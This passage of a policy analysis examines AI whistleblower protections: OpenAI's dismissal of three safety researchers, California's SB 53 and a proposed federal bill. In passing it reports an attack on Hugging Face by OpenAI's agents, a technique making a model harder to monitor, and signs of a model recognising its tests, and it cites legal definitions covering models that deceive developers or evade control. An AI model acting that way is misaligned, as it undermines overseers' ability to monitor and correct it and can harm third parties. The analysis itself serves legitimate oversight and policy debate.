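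OpenAI told the Journal that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures and broken the trust their work required. The company later said it had reached this conclusion after "a thorough investigation", according to a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out. It also said the three had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to WNYC's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). In an internal memo that OpenAI shared with reporters, an unnamed research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

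On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, including the Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that they did not believe their dealings with outsiders had gone beyond the mandates of their jobs. Each also described on X what the company had told them.

| | Work at OpenAI | Reason the researcher reports hearing | Researcher's answer |
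|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Research on monitoring models' reasoning; contact for METR | The way he communicated with METR, given verbally and without details | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that the company was still developing |
| Balesni | Tests for misalignment; work with other companies to keep models monitorable | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He coordinated with board members and executives, removed sensitive details and never shared the company's intellectual property |
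| Wang | Co-leading work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe | Opening an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, and reported the accidental click within minutes |

On 1 September The Information had published an article about a technique behind Astra that might make the model harder to monitor. The three also denied leaking the information and said the leak had damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits. They had heard rumours about a shared board memo too, but wrote that nobody at OpenAI had ever raised this with them.

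OpenAI had not published its evidence. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members involved*, reports that the company described an unspecified pattern of misconduct by the three and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. An employer can have respectable reasons for withholding evidence, such as protecting the privacy of former staff or not repeating the sensitive information in public. But privacy would not have stopped OpenAI from telling each researcher in writing what they had done wrong. Korbak says he got nothing in writing, and Balesni publicly invited the company to send its concerns to them directly.

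OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had set messages to disappear in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt. He was then a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that had examined the breach with METR. This information is second-hand and comes from Constantin's article about a letter from members of Congress. Disappearing messages fit either account, since someone passing on secrets would want them, but many security researchers use them out of habit. They also make it harder for OpenAI to prove that the chats contained confidential material, and for the researchers to prove that they didn't.

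Both sides could be sincere. OpenAI refers to "clear policies", while the researchers describe an unprecedented investigation in which the company made up the rules as it went along. An employee could believe that a conversation with METR was part of the job and still break a written rule about what to share. Settling this would require comparing the messages with the rules in force when they were sent. Wang's case is different because she agrees that she opened the email, and the dispute is over whether she deserved to be dismissed for an accident she reported herself.

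OpenAI has good reason to control what its staff tell outsiders. METR and Redwood would get little access if companies couldn't trust the people handling confidential information. But OpenAI had also assigned Korbak to work closely with outsiders. Its reporting policy deals with reports to the company and to government authorities, so it gives little guidance to a researcher explaining a worrying result to an outside evaluator.

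The three researchers were most worried about the effect on their former colleagues. They wrote that if someone could now be fired for conduct that was normal a month earlier, everyone at OpenAI would have to guess what was allowed. So far the evidence for this chilling effect is mostly their own account, and they have an obvious interest in the dispute. The effect is plausible, though, even if OpenAI dismissed them for serious misconduct that it has good reasons not to describe. A colleague who sees only that three safety researchers lost their jobs after talking to outside experts may still decide to say less.

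They recommended that OpenAI set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations, which would be easy to carry out. They also asked it to keep its promise to embed independent evaluators, and feared it would use the dismissals as an excuse to cut ties with METR. In the memo, the research leader "strongly" agreed with the recommendations, and in November OpenAI announced an agreement with METR, so their fear has not come true.

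Koch and two co-authors were more critical, pointing out that OpenAI dismissed the three researchers two days after Brockman signed a White House accord committing companies to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. The timing is awkward for OpenAI, but whether the company was hypocritical depends on what the researchers shared, which is disputed.

### The letter from 20 House Democrats

On 29 October Casar and 19 other House Democrats wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. They called the three researchers "apparent whistleblowers" and asked him to promise not to fire people who share safety information. According to Constantin, the letter contained 11 sets of questions. The lawmakers asked what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why that was grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety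 groups or oversight bodies.

The letter connected the year's two disputes. The lawmakers cited the emails about monitoring and noted that OpenAI had not mentioned the warnings in them on 31 August, when it replied to Casar's questions from earlier that month about its security incidents. Congress apparently learned about the emails from a newspaper a month later. The lawmakers also asked OpenAI to keep its most capable models paused until independent oversight was in place.

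The members of Congress asked OpenAI to reply by 13 November. OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply by then or in the three weeks since. It may have answered privately, and companies do not have to answer letters from individual members of Congress. A full reply would be valuable because outsiders cannot collect the evidence needed to answer the question about other dismissals.

### The safety executive dismissed in January

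OpenAI had faced a similar accusation after it dismissed a senior safety executive in January. She had opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT, warning that it would harm users and that the company's safeguards against child exploitation were not effective enough, according to Demand Progress' *OpenAI Recklessness Shows Need for State AI Laws* (2026). Demand Progress, an advocacy group that campaigns for such laws, was relying on a Wall Street Journal report.

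The Journal also reported that OpenAI said her departure had nothing to do with any issue she had raised. The company had told her the reason was sex discrimination against a male colleague. She said that allegation was completely false.

Her warning was about a product launch, and both parts of it could have been true even if no one had broken a rule. It would have counted as an AI safety concern under the policy OpenAI adopted the same month. But OpenAI gave a reason for her dismissal that was unrelated to the warning, and a promise not to retaliate is of little use to an employee who can't show that the stated reason is false.

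### Why the cause is hard to establish

In each of these dismissals, someone voiced a concern or worked closely with outside safety experts and then lost their job. This is weaker evidence of retaliation than it seems, because raising concerns is part of a safety researcher's job. Almost any safety researcher OpenAI dismissed, for any reason, would have raised one recently. It would be much more suspicious if OpenAI dismissed an accountant soon after they warned about a dangerous model.

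It would help to know how OpenAI treated comparable employees. Its account would look weaker if others had been just as careless with sensitive information and kept their jobs, and stronger if others had talked to METR just as freely without any trouble. A company can also have two motives at once. It might find a real breach of policy but enforce the rule strictly only because the person had become a nuisance.

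Korbak and his colleagues don't connect the dismissals with the emails in their letter. Readers might, because the Times published its story two days before the Journal reported that the three had gone.

The link between the ignored warning and the breach is uncertain for a different reason. Newspapers write about warnings that come before disasters. Outsiders would probably never have heard if executives had turned down 20 similar warnings and nothing had gone wrong, or if a warning had led to better monitoring and prevented an attack. Published figures on how OpenAI handles safety concerns would at least show whether this response was unusual.

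## California's SB 53 and its catastrophic risk clause

OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco, so California law determines what many of their staff can report without risking dismissal. Since January 2026 the state has protected some employees of AI developers who warn of a possible catastrophe, even if nobody has broken a rule. Protection depends on the employee's job, the kind of disaster and the number of people it could hurt.

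### The older law on violations

California already had a whistleblower law covering employees in every industry, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code. According to Counsel Stack's *California Statutes* (2026), an employer may not stop an employee from taking information to a government agency, a superior, or a colleague with the authority to investigate or correct the problem, or retaliate against an employee who does so. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the information reveals a violation of the law.

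Before SB 53, the evaluation lead would have struggled to meet that condition, because no California law specified how well a company had to test its models. The bill's three sponsors, all advocacy groups, made this point in a letter quoted in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). They wrote that a safety hazard in an older industry probably violates some existing rule, so the law already protects a person who reports it, but AI companies face few such rules.

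### Two routes under SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million count as large and have extra duties. The full text is in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

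Any employee can use the first route, because SB 53 placed several new legal duties on AI developers and section 1102.5 protects employees who report violations. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and must summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days, and must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

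SB 53 gives some of a company's own promises legal force. A large developer that skips a test its framework requires breaks California law, and even an accountant who reports the omission is protected. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* considers the wider range of reportable violations the Act's major success.

Each company decides what its framework promises. The Act lists ten topics that a framework must address, including capability thresholds and the security of model weights, but sets no standard for any of them. It may also be unclear which documents count as a framework. An employee could argue that the Act's broad definition of a framework covers OpenAI's voluntary Preparedness Framework as well as its Frontier Governance Framework, but OpenAI might well disagree.

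The second route doesn't require a violation. A covered employee may report that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" because of a catastrophic risk. Covered employees are those responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, deaths or injuries after a developer loses control of a model, and theft of a model's weights that causes harm. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

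| | Report of a violation | Report of a catastrophic danger |
|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Any employee | Covered employees |
| What they may report | A breach of the law, including SB 53 | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, with or without a breach |
| Who may receive it | A government or law enforcement agency, a superior, or a colleague who can investigate or correct it | The Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct it |

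Neither route protects a disclosure to a journalist or to an outside evaluator such as METR.

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier developer's work on a foundation model, or its storage, use or release of one, will materially contribute to a disaster. (A foundation model is a general-purpose model trained on broad data.) The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. It must also arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

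1. It gives expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
2. It carries out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, or does something else without oversight that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
3. It evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from information that is already public in much the same form, from lawful activity of the federal government, and from harm involving other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in a company's share value doesn't count as property damage.

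Suppose an employee fears that a model will help someone release a nerve agent in a railway station. An attack that would kill 60 people is above the threshold, but one that would kill 40 and seriously injure nobody is below it. The Institute for Law & AI objects that a risk of 49 deaths would not be bad enough to report. The same is true of 50. But the definition appears to count the dead and the seriously injured together. An attack that killed 40 people would probably injure many more, so the employee should estimate both deaths and serious injuries.

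If the model helped 40 unconnected poisoners kill five people each, 200 people would die, but no single poisoning would come close to the threshold. The employee could argue that releasing the model was the single incident, although the definition fits each poisoning better.

The July 2025 version of the bill would have treated these cases differently. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the threshold was more than 100 people, but the harm could arise from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". That version also included cyberattacks in which the model only assisted.

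| Feared harm | July 2025 bill | Act as passed |
|---|---|---|
| 40 deaths in one nerve agent attack, no serious injuries | Not covered | Not covered |
| 40 deaths and 20 serious injuries in one attack | Not covered | Probably covered |
| 60 deaths in one attack | Not covered | Covered |
| 200 deaths in 40 separate poisonings | Perhaps covered, as a course of conduct | Probably not covered |
| 500 deaths in one cyberattack that people direct with a model's help | Covered | Not covered |

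The Act sets a minimum number of casualties but no minimum probability. A near-certain risk that a model will kill 40 people falls outside the definition, while a 1% chance that it will kill 10,000 might fall inside if a court considered that chance material. Nobody can calculate such figures with much confidence for a new model, and the Institute for Law & AI worries that employees who can't calculate them will stay silent.

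The Act requires only reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists, but some critics have made the test sound even harder than it is. Tracy Rosenberg of the advocacy group Oakland Privacy told the San Francisco Public Press that a whistleblower would need a crystal ball and demonstrable proof of the damage. A catastrophic risk is by definition something that may happen in the future, yet the newspaper also listed reports made before any harm occurs as unprotected. The confusion may come from the list of critical safety incidents, most of which involve actual harm. That list helps determine which employees the clause covers, but those employees don't have to wait for such an incident before reporting a danger.

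### The evaluation lead and a colleague

The evaluation lead is almost certainly a covered employee, since the lead's job is to assess whether models could cause this kind of harm. The "duty speech" argument, that the lead was merely doing the job, looks weak under SB 53 because the clause protects people with such jobs. The lead may already have made a protected disclosure by objecting to executives who had authority over the lead.

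It is harder to show that the lead has reasonable cause to believe there is a specific danger. A weak test leaves the company unsure whether the model is dangerous, but it isn't evidence that it is. If the lead knows only that the testers made too few attempts, the company could argue that the lead had identified a gap in the company's knowledge rather than a specific danger.

The lead would have a much better case if the model had failed to give usable instructions for making a pathogen in the official test, but had then given them in a few longer runs. In that case, the report should explain what the model did, how someone could use the instructions, why more than 50 people might be hurt, and why the same help isn't already public. A report that merely called the tests inadequate might be a more honest account of what is known, but it would be less likely to qualify.

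The lead might also find a violation in what the company publishes. Suppose its summary of the risk assessment states that the model showed no dangerous capability, but omits the signs that the model had recognised the tests. The lead could reasonably think this misleading and report it. The company could reply that its statement was reasonable and made in good faith, which is a defence under the Act. But the lead would need only reasonable cause to suspect a violation, and so would be protected even if that defence succeeded.

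A colleague who builds consumer products and happens to see the same pathogen instructions can report the misleading summary, but probably has no protection under SB 53 for reporting the danger itself, however strong the evidence.

It is unclear exactly which employees are covered. The Institute for Law & AI thinks most employees whose work relates to AI safety probably are. Information security staff might be too, because stealing a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident if it leads to loss of property. But a court might limit coverage to the safety team, or even to members of that team who work on catastrophic risks. Coxon, who worked on pretraining at Anthropic, might well not have been covered.

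Contractors have no protection under either route, even if a company hires them to attack its models to find weaknesses. They might be able to argue in court that long-term, full-time work for one company made them employees. Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, points out that employees outside the covered group might be able to sue over dismissals that violate public policy. California courts already allow such claims, which don't depend on SB 53's definitions.

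### The anonymous internal channel

A large frontier developer must also provide a "reasonable internal process" through which covered employees can anonymously report catastrophic dangers and breaches of the Act. Every month it must tell the reporter how its investigation is going and what it has done in response. At least once a quarter it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the reporter has accused of wrongdoing.

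The quarterly rule would help the evaluation lead in a way that OpenAI's published policy doesn't, because a large developer's directors must see the lead's report even if Compliance considers the matter closed. But they may see it up to three months later, when the model may already be in use. The executives who approved the release will probably see it too, since the lead disagrees with them but hasn't accused them of wrongdoing.

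The monthly updates are similarly limited. They would stop a company from ignoring the lead for half a year, but the company could report each month that it had reviewed the concern and planned no action. The Act does not require it to give reasons or have someone independent examine the tests.

The Act also doesn't explain what makes a reporting process reasonable. A company could put its legal department in charge, which might deter some employees from using it. The Act doesn't explicitly forbid companies from trying to identify who sent an anonymous report, and the Institute for Law & AI warns that they will often be able to, especially if they open the channel only to a small group of safety staff.

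An employee who uses the channel may have less protection than they expect. They can send a report if they believe in good faith that it shows a danger or a violation, but they are protected from retaliation only if they have *reasonable cause* to believe it. Good faith mainly requires sincerity, while reasonable cause depends on the evidence.

Suppose an engineer sincerely fears that a model will escape the company's control, but has only a hunch and one odd line of output. The engineer may use the company's anonymous reporting channel. But if the company identifies and dismisses them, a court may find that they lacked reasonable cause for their belief, and they would then have no retaliation claim under this section. Anyone who reports should therefore keep a record of their evidence, within the company's rules on confidential material, because they might have to show a year later that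 their belief was reasonable.

### What a punished employee can win

In court, the rules on proof favour the employee. The employee has to show that the protected report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by the much higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons anyway. This would help employees when the company had mixed motives.

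A judge can also order temporary relief before the case ends, and an appeal doesn't automatically suspend the order. When deciding whether to grant relief, the judge must consider the chilling effect on other covered employees. If the employee wins, the company may have to pay their legal fees. Other remedies are less clear. The Institute for Law & AI writes that a whistleblower who sues would be entitled to damages, while Luskin objects that the Act doesn't spell out back pay or compensatory and punitive damages and expects litigation over them.

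The state's penalty for retaliation is small. SB 53 doesn't set a fine for it, so the Institute for Law & AI looks to the general whistleblower law, under which the state can fine an employer up to $10,000 per violation. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the minimum for a large developer, takes in that much in under 11 minutes. By comparison, a company can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own safety framework. A company is much more likely to worry about a retaliation lawsuit, the legal fees and the publicity than about a $10,000 fine.

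The Act also bars contracts that prevent a covered employee from making these reports, so OpenAI could not lawfully use terms like those in its old exit agreements to stop its current safety staff from reporting to the Attorney General. The Act doesn't mention former employees.

### What the Attorney General can do

Covered employees can report to the California Attorney General through an existing whistleblower hotline. The state must keep the identities of the caller and the employer confidential during the initial review, according to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a September hearing. The Institute for Law & AI therefore seems too harsh in criticising the lack of any confidentiality requirement for outside reports, although the committee did not describe a similar guarantee for later stages.

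The Attorney General can sue the company for a penalty if the lead reports a violation, but the Act specifies no response if the lead reports only a danger. It doesn't empower the Attorney General to stop a lawful release, or require the office to test the model or answer the lead. The Institute for Law & AI concludes that the office has "no clear mandate to intervene" without a violation, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks.

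The report could still be useful, because the Attorney General may pass it to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or another state agency after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security. The office could also check whether the danger involves a violation. If the lead says that the model can help make a pathogen, an investigator could check whether the company followed its own framework and described the model truthfully. But if the company did both, the Attorney General would have a disagreement between experts and no obvious way to act on it.

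Outsiders can't easily tell how often employees have used the clause since January 2026, because the state's public records law doesn't apply to covered employees' reports. From 1 January 2027 the Attorney General must publish a yearly anonymized summary of the reports the office has reviewed. The summary will not include concerns raised only inside a company, so a count of zero would not show that nobody had raised a catastrophic danger.

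The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents resembles two of the three kinds of conduct on the Act's list: a cyberattack without human oversight and an escape from the developer's control. But under the clause, a covered employee who had warned of the attack in advance would have needed reasonable cause to expect more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. A warning that agents might break into one company's servers probably wouldn't meet that standard, but a warning that they could disable a hospital network might.

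### How the protected group shrank

The bill originally protected any employee of the developers it covered. By July 2025 it also protected outside organisations that helped a developer assess or manage catastrophic risk, along with their staff. In amendments dated 5 September, less than a month before the governor signed the bill, lawmakers removed the protection for outside organisations and their staff and limited the catastrophic risk clause to covered employees. They also required a "specific and substantial danger", where the July bill had required only that the developer's activities pose a catastrophic risk.

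Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, gave the San Francisco Public Press the fullest explanation. AI companies had told the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, that insiders might reveal proprietary information. Gandhi thought that if the law protected too many people, more of them might use it unfairly against the companies, and he wanted to balance public safety against trade secrets. At the September hearing, Gandhi's colleague Adam Billen told lawmakers that the final amendments came from negotiations with the governor's administration and other stakeholders, according to CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). Wiener later said he could not recall the details.

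The worry about trade secrets doesn't justify the cut very well. The clause protects reports only to government authorities and to certain people inside the company, and the public can't request the reports. Safety staff, who kept their protection, also know many of a company's most sensitive secrets. A better reason for the limit is that safety staff are usually best placed to judge whether a danger is real. But this doesn't explain why the law excludes outside testers, who may have studied the same model just as closely.

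The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations wanted the clause removed entirely. In a letter quoted in the September analysis, they argued that existing law ties protection to illegal acts so that everyone knows what it covers. They wrote that researchers may disagree sharply about what is risky and that words such as "substantial" are subjective. They are right that the clause is harder to apply than a rule about violations. But a mistaken report to the Attorney General doesn't stop a release or prove anything against the company, so some vagueness seems acceptable.

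### Whether protecting only violations rewards weak policies

California could have chosen a halfway position and protected employees who report dangerous conduct that breaks a company's own policy but no law. A working group convened by the governor seemed to suggest this in a draft report in early 2025. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, comments published by the Institute for Law & AI but written in a personal capacity, Bullock and Arnold (2025) argued that such a law would backfire because a company could narrow its employees' protection by adopting a weaker policy.

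Suppose one developer promises to give a model at least 20 attempts at every dangerous task, while another promises only "appropriate" testing. If both make five attempts, only the first developer's employees can report a broken promise, even though the tests were equally weak. A vaguer promise would have made the first developer less vulnerable to complaints.

SB 53's route for reporting violations also gives large developers an incentive to keep their promises vague, because precise promises make it easier for an employee to report a breach and for the Attorney General to seek a penalty. The catastrophic risk clause partly corrects this by letting covered employees report a catastrophic danger even if the company has broken no promise. The incentive remains for smaller dangers and for employees who aren't covered.

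How much this matters depends on what else a company considers. Precise promises can help it win customers and recruit safety researchers, and a $1 million penalty is small for a leading developer. The Act also requires a company to address every listed topic and publish a justification for any material change, so it can't simply abandon its framework. Anthropic expected the law to strengthen commitments, arguing in a letter supporting the bill that without such a law, competition would give companies growing reasons to "dial back" their safety programmes. Both predictions could be right, since the law might keep companies from dropping their frameworks while encouraging vaguer ones.

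Anthropic loosened several commitments in its Responsible Scaling Policy less than two months after SB 53 took effect, as we would expect if Bullock and Arnold are right. But this is weak evidence for their argument, because the company had other serious reasons for the change. It also keeps separate documents for its legal obligations, so loosening the policy may not have changed what the state could enforce.

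If Anthropic and OpenAI consistently make more precise promises in their voluntary policies than in the documents they write for regulators, that would be much stronger evidence that legal enforcement encourages vagueness.

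## Laws that protect warnings of danger without a violation

California's SB 53 protects a warning about lawful conduct only if it comes from certain employees and concerns a possible disaster that would cause more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Several other laws, and one bill before the US Congress, set no minimum level of harm.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Six US senators, three from each party, introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in May of that year. LawAI, the Institute for Law & AI, traces the bill partly to the controversy over OpenAI's exit agreements. The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report any of three things:

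1. A violation of federal law during the development, deployment or use of AI.
2. "Any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.
3. A security lapse that "could potentially allow" someone to steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI.

The bill confusingly labels the first two "AI violations", although the second doesn't require a breach of any law. The third doesn't either. An engineer who found that a contractor could copy a model's weights would not have to show that this broke a rule or would hurt anyone.

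The reporter needs only a reasonable belief, and may go to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, a member of Congress, a supervisor or a colleague with the authority to act. Someone whose employer retaliates could complain to the Secretary of Labor, and sue if there was no final decision within 180 days. A successful claimant would get the job back, double back pay, and compensation including legal fees. Employers could not use a contract to remove these rights or force the dispute into arbitration.

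OnLabor, a labour law blog, argues that the bill is better than SB 53 because it protects more people and more kinds of disclosure. As written, the bill is clearly broader. It would protect a consumer product engineer who reported seeing a model give instructions for making a pathogen, while SB 53's danger clause probably would not.

### How the bill would treat the evaluation lead

The evaluation lead, who thinks a model passed only because the tests were weak, would qualify as an employee. If the model had given usable pathogen instructions in a few longer runs, the lead could point to a fairly specific danger. The words "may pose" should also help the lead, since nobody can be certain what a new model will do after release.

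The requirement of a "failure to appropriately respond" is a bigger obstacle. When the lead first tells a manager about the pathogen runs, the company has not had a chance to respond, so it could argue that the lead was not reporting a failure. After the executives have heard the objection and approved the release, the company could argue that it responded by hearing the objection.

In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an analysis for AIWI and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) recommend deleting the phrase. They point out that the bill doesn't define an appropriate response and that no other federal whistleblower law has this requirement. A whistleblower would have to show both that there was a danger and that the employer's response to it was inadequate, and an employer could cite even a cosmetic response in its defence. The burden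 may be a little lighter than they suggest, because the lead would need only a reasonable belief that the response was inadequate, but the lead would still have to dispute the company's judgment.

The phrase might spare a company liability if it has already dealt with a danger, but deleting the phrase would do such a company little harm. The bill penalises only retaliation, so the company could avoid liability by not retaliating against the reporter.

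A warning that reveals trade secrets may not be protected. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains that the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act gives immunity to people who disclose a trade secret to the government in confidence, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. That immunity doesn't cover a warning about a lawful danger. The bill adds no immunity of its own and protects only a "lawful act" of providing information, so a company could argue that a detailed report to Congress was an unlawful disclosure of trade secrets and had no protection. The lead could reply that Congress must have meant to allow the reports listed in the bill. A court might well agree, but until one did, it would be safer to describe the danger without the technical details.

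### Status and proposed amendments

The Senate sent the bill to its committee on health, education, labor and pensions the day it was introduced. More than a year later, the bill had not come to a vote.

The sponsors then tried a faster route. In June 2026, Senators Grassley and Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). This appears to be amendment 6115, which the Congressional Record (2026) lists for 24 June as "ordered to lie on the table", meaning that the senators had filed it and could ask for a vote later. There is no sign that the Senate has adopted it. Any bill that has not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

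Gitau and colleagues published their amendments in July, and Sayidali and colleagues argued for some of them in August. Sayidali and colleagues praised the bill for protecting disclosures of danger and focused on three other gaps. They did not mention the "appropriately respond" problem, although all three of them had criticised the phrase in July.

The bill makes a confidentiality agreement unenforceable against a whistleblower but doesn't forbid the company to impose it. Employees who don't know the agreement is unenforceable may stay silent. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has a rule against impeding reports to it, and can penalise a company for a silencing agreement even if nobody was silenced. One penalty in fiscal year 2024 was $18 million. Gitau and colleagues want a similar rule for AI.

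The second gap concerns outside testers. The bill defines an employer as someone who pays the worker, so an unpaid academic who tests a model has no protection, and an evaluator paid by a non-profit has none against the AI company. Gitau and colleagues propose protecting anyone a company has given access to a non-public system under a written agreement. This would be a major improvement because outsiders do some of the most important tests.

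The third is equity, because the bill doubles back pay without specifying whether that includes shares. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put Anthropic engineers' median pay at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. If a court counted only salary, doubling a year of it would roughly equal one year's ordinary total pay, so the doubling would do little more than replace the missing shares. It also wouldn't address a threat to cancel shares from earlier years.

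Gitau and colleagues also proposed several changes that the August article did not take up:

- A fine of up to 1% of worldwide revenue for each act of retaliation.
- Protection for reports that a company has broken state AI laws.
- A presumption that any punishment within 90 days of a report is retaliation.
- Help for employees who would lose their visas with their jobs.
- Protection for going public after other channels fail, or when the danger is imminent and serious.

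The last proposal is close to the fourth principle of the "Right to Warn" letter. Its supporters seem ambivalent about it. Ganz and Koch declined to recommend it in their drafting guide, also published in July 2026, because it would be unprecedented in the United States. It would be new for most private employees, but one group of American workers already has broader protection.

### The standard for federal employees

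The bill's phrase "substantial and specific danger" comes from section 2302 of title 5 of the United States Code, which protects employees of the US government. Under that section, an agency may not punish an employee for disclosing information that the employee reasonably believes is evidence of such a danger "to public health or safety". The section separately protects reports of violations of law, gross mismanagement, gross waste of funds and abuse of authority, so a danger doesn't have to involve any of these.

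The law does not limit who may receive the information, unless a statute specifically prohibits the disclosure or an executive order requires secrecy. A federal employee can therefore report a danger to a newspaper and still be protected. Secret information must go to an inspector general, the Office of Special Counsel or another authorised recipient.

A court judges whether a belief was reasonable by asking whether a disinterested observer who knew the essential facts "could reasonably conclude" the same thing. The word "could" matters in disputes about AI because two reasonable observers may reach different conclusions from the same facts, so an agency can't defeat the claim just by finding an expert who disagrees.

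A similar law protects employees of federal contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Gitau and colleagues cite it as a model for protecting outside testers. Leading AI developers sell their models to the government, so some of their staff might already be able to use this law, but it is unclear how closely the danger must be connected to the government contract. A worry about a consumer release could easily be too remote from the contract to qualify. Both chambers of Congress have approved versions of a bill to strengthen the law, according to FedManager's *Congress Approves Expanded Whistleblower Protections for Federal Contractors*. The bill's main purpose is to stop federal officials from ordering contractors to retaliate, so it would not settle whether the law covers warnings about consumer releases.

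### Chambers v. Department of the Interior

In the leading case on the federal standard, Teresa Chambers, chief of the United States Park Police, told The Washington Post in December 2003 that her force was stretched too thin. She said accidents had increased on the Baltimore-Washington Parkway, where two officers were often on patrol instead of the recommended four. The Department of the Interior dismissed her in 2004.

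Her case reached the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit twice. In 2008 the court set out factors for deciding whether a danger is substantial and specific, and in 2010 it applied them and ruled that she had made protected disclosures.

The factors are the likelihood of the harm, when it may occur, and its nature. A danger that could cause harm only under "speculative or improbable conditions" doesn't qualify. Harm in the near future counts for more than harm in the distant future. The court treated likelihood and timing as evidence of whether a danger is specific, and the possible consequences as evidence of whether it is substantial.

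All of them favored Chambers. Accidents had already increased, she had identified a specific road and a shortage of officers, and car accidents can be fatal. In 2011 the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employment disputes, ordered the department to reinstate her, more than six years after her dismissal.

The case supports Sayidali and colleagues' claim that American courts don't require a catastrophe before an employee may speak up. A few extra accidents on one road would fall far below the threshold in SB 53. But the same court has rejected vaguer warnings. In *Herman v. Department of Justice* (1999), it denied protection to a prison psychologist who had complained about inadequate arrangements for suicide watches, repeating an earlier formula that excludes any "negligible, remote, or ill-defined peril".

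### Disagreement with a lawful decision

An agency can usually describe a warning of this kind as a policy dispute. Chambers's superiors had to divide a limited number of officers among monuments, parks and roads, and no law required them to put four on the parkway.

The Merit Systems Protection Board had judged her warnings by a rule borrowed from cases on gross mismanagement. Under that rule, an employee who disputes a policy is protected only if the policy is wrong beyond reasonable debate. In 2008 the Federal Circuit held that the rule did not apply to reports of danger.

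Congress dealt with the same problem in 2012. Under the amended law, a communication about a policy decision that "lawfully" exercises discretionary authority doesn't count as a disclosure unless the employee reasonably believes the communication is evidence of one of the listed wrongs or dangers. The law therefore protects an employee who has evidence that an agency's priorities will get people killed, even if an official chose them lawfully, but not one who merely thinks the priorities are wrong.

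For a federal employee, the official's authority to decide doesn't end the matter, whereas in OpenAI's safety track, Compliance can close a concern once the right people have made an informed decision. The evaluation lead would benefit from a rule like the federal one, because the executives had the authority to approve the release and used it lawfully. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act has no clause on policy decisions, but if Congress kept the words about an appropriate response, a company could use them to make the policy argument anyway.

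### A risk with no known probability

The court in Chambers could rely on familiar facts about roads. Nobody has comparable records for a newly trained model, so likelihood would probably be the most difficult factor in an AI case.

A danger's severity may not make up for its low probability, because the federal standard requires the danger to be both substantial and specific. A judge who thought the chain of events improbable might find that the danger wasn't specific and never weigh how many people could die. A warning about a 1% chance of killing 10,000 people could therefore go unprotected, even though the expected number of deaths is the same as if 100 people were certain to die.

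Suppose the lead reports that the model gave working pathogen instructions in 3 of 40 long runs, that ordinary users can make runs of the same length, and that the company will release the model next week. Nobody can calculate the chance of an attack, but the lead has identified a capability, a way to misuse it and a release date. A disinterested observer could reasonably conclude that the danger is real.

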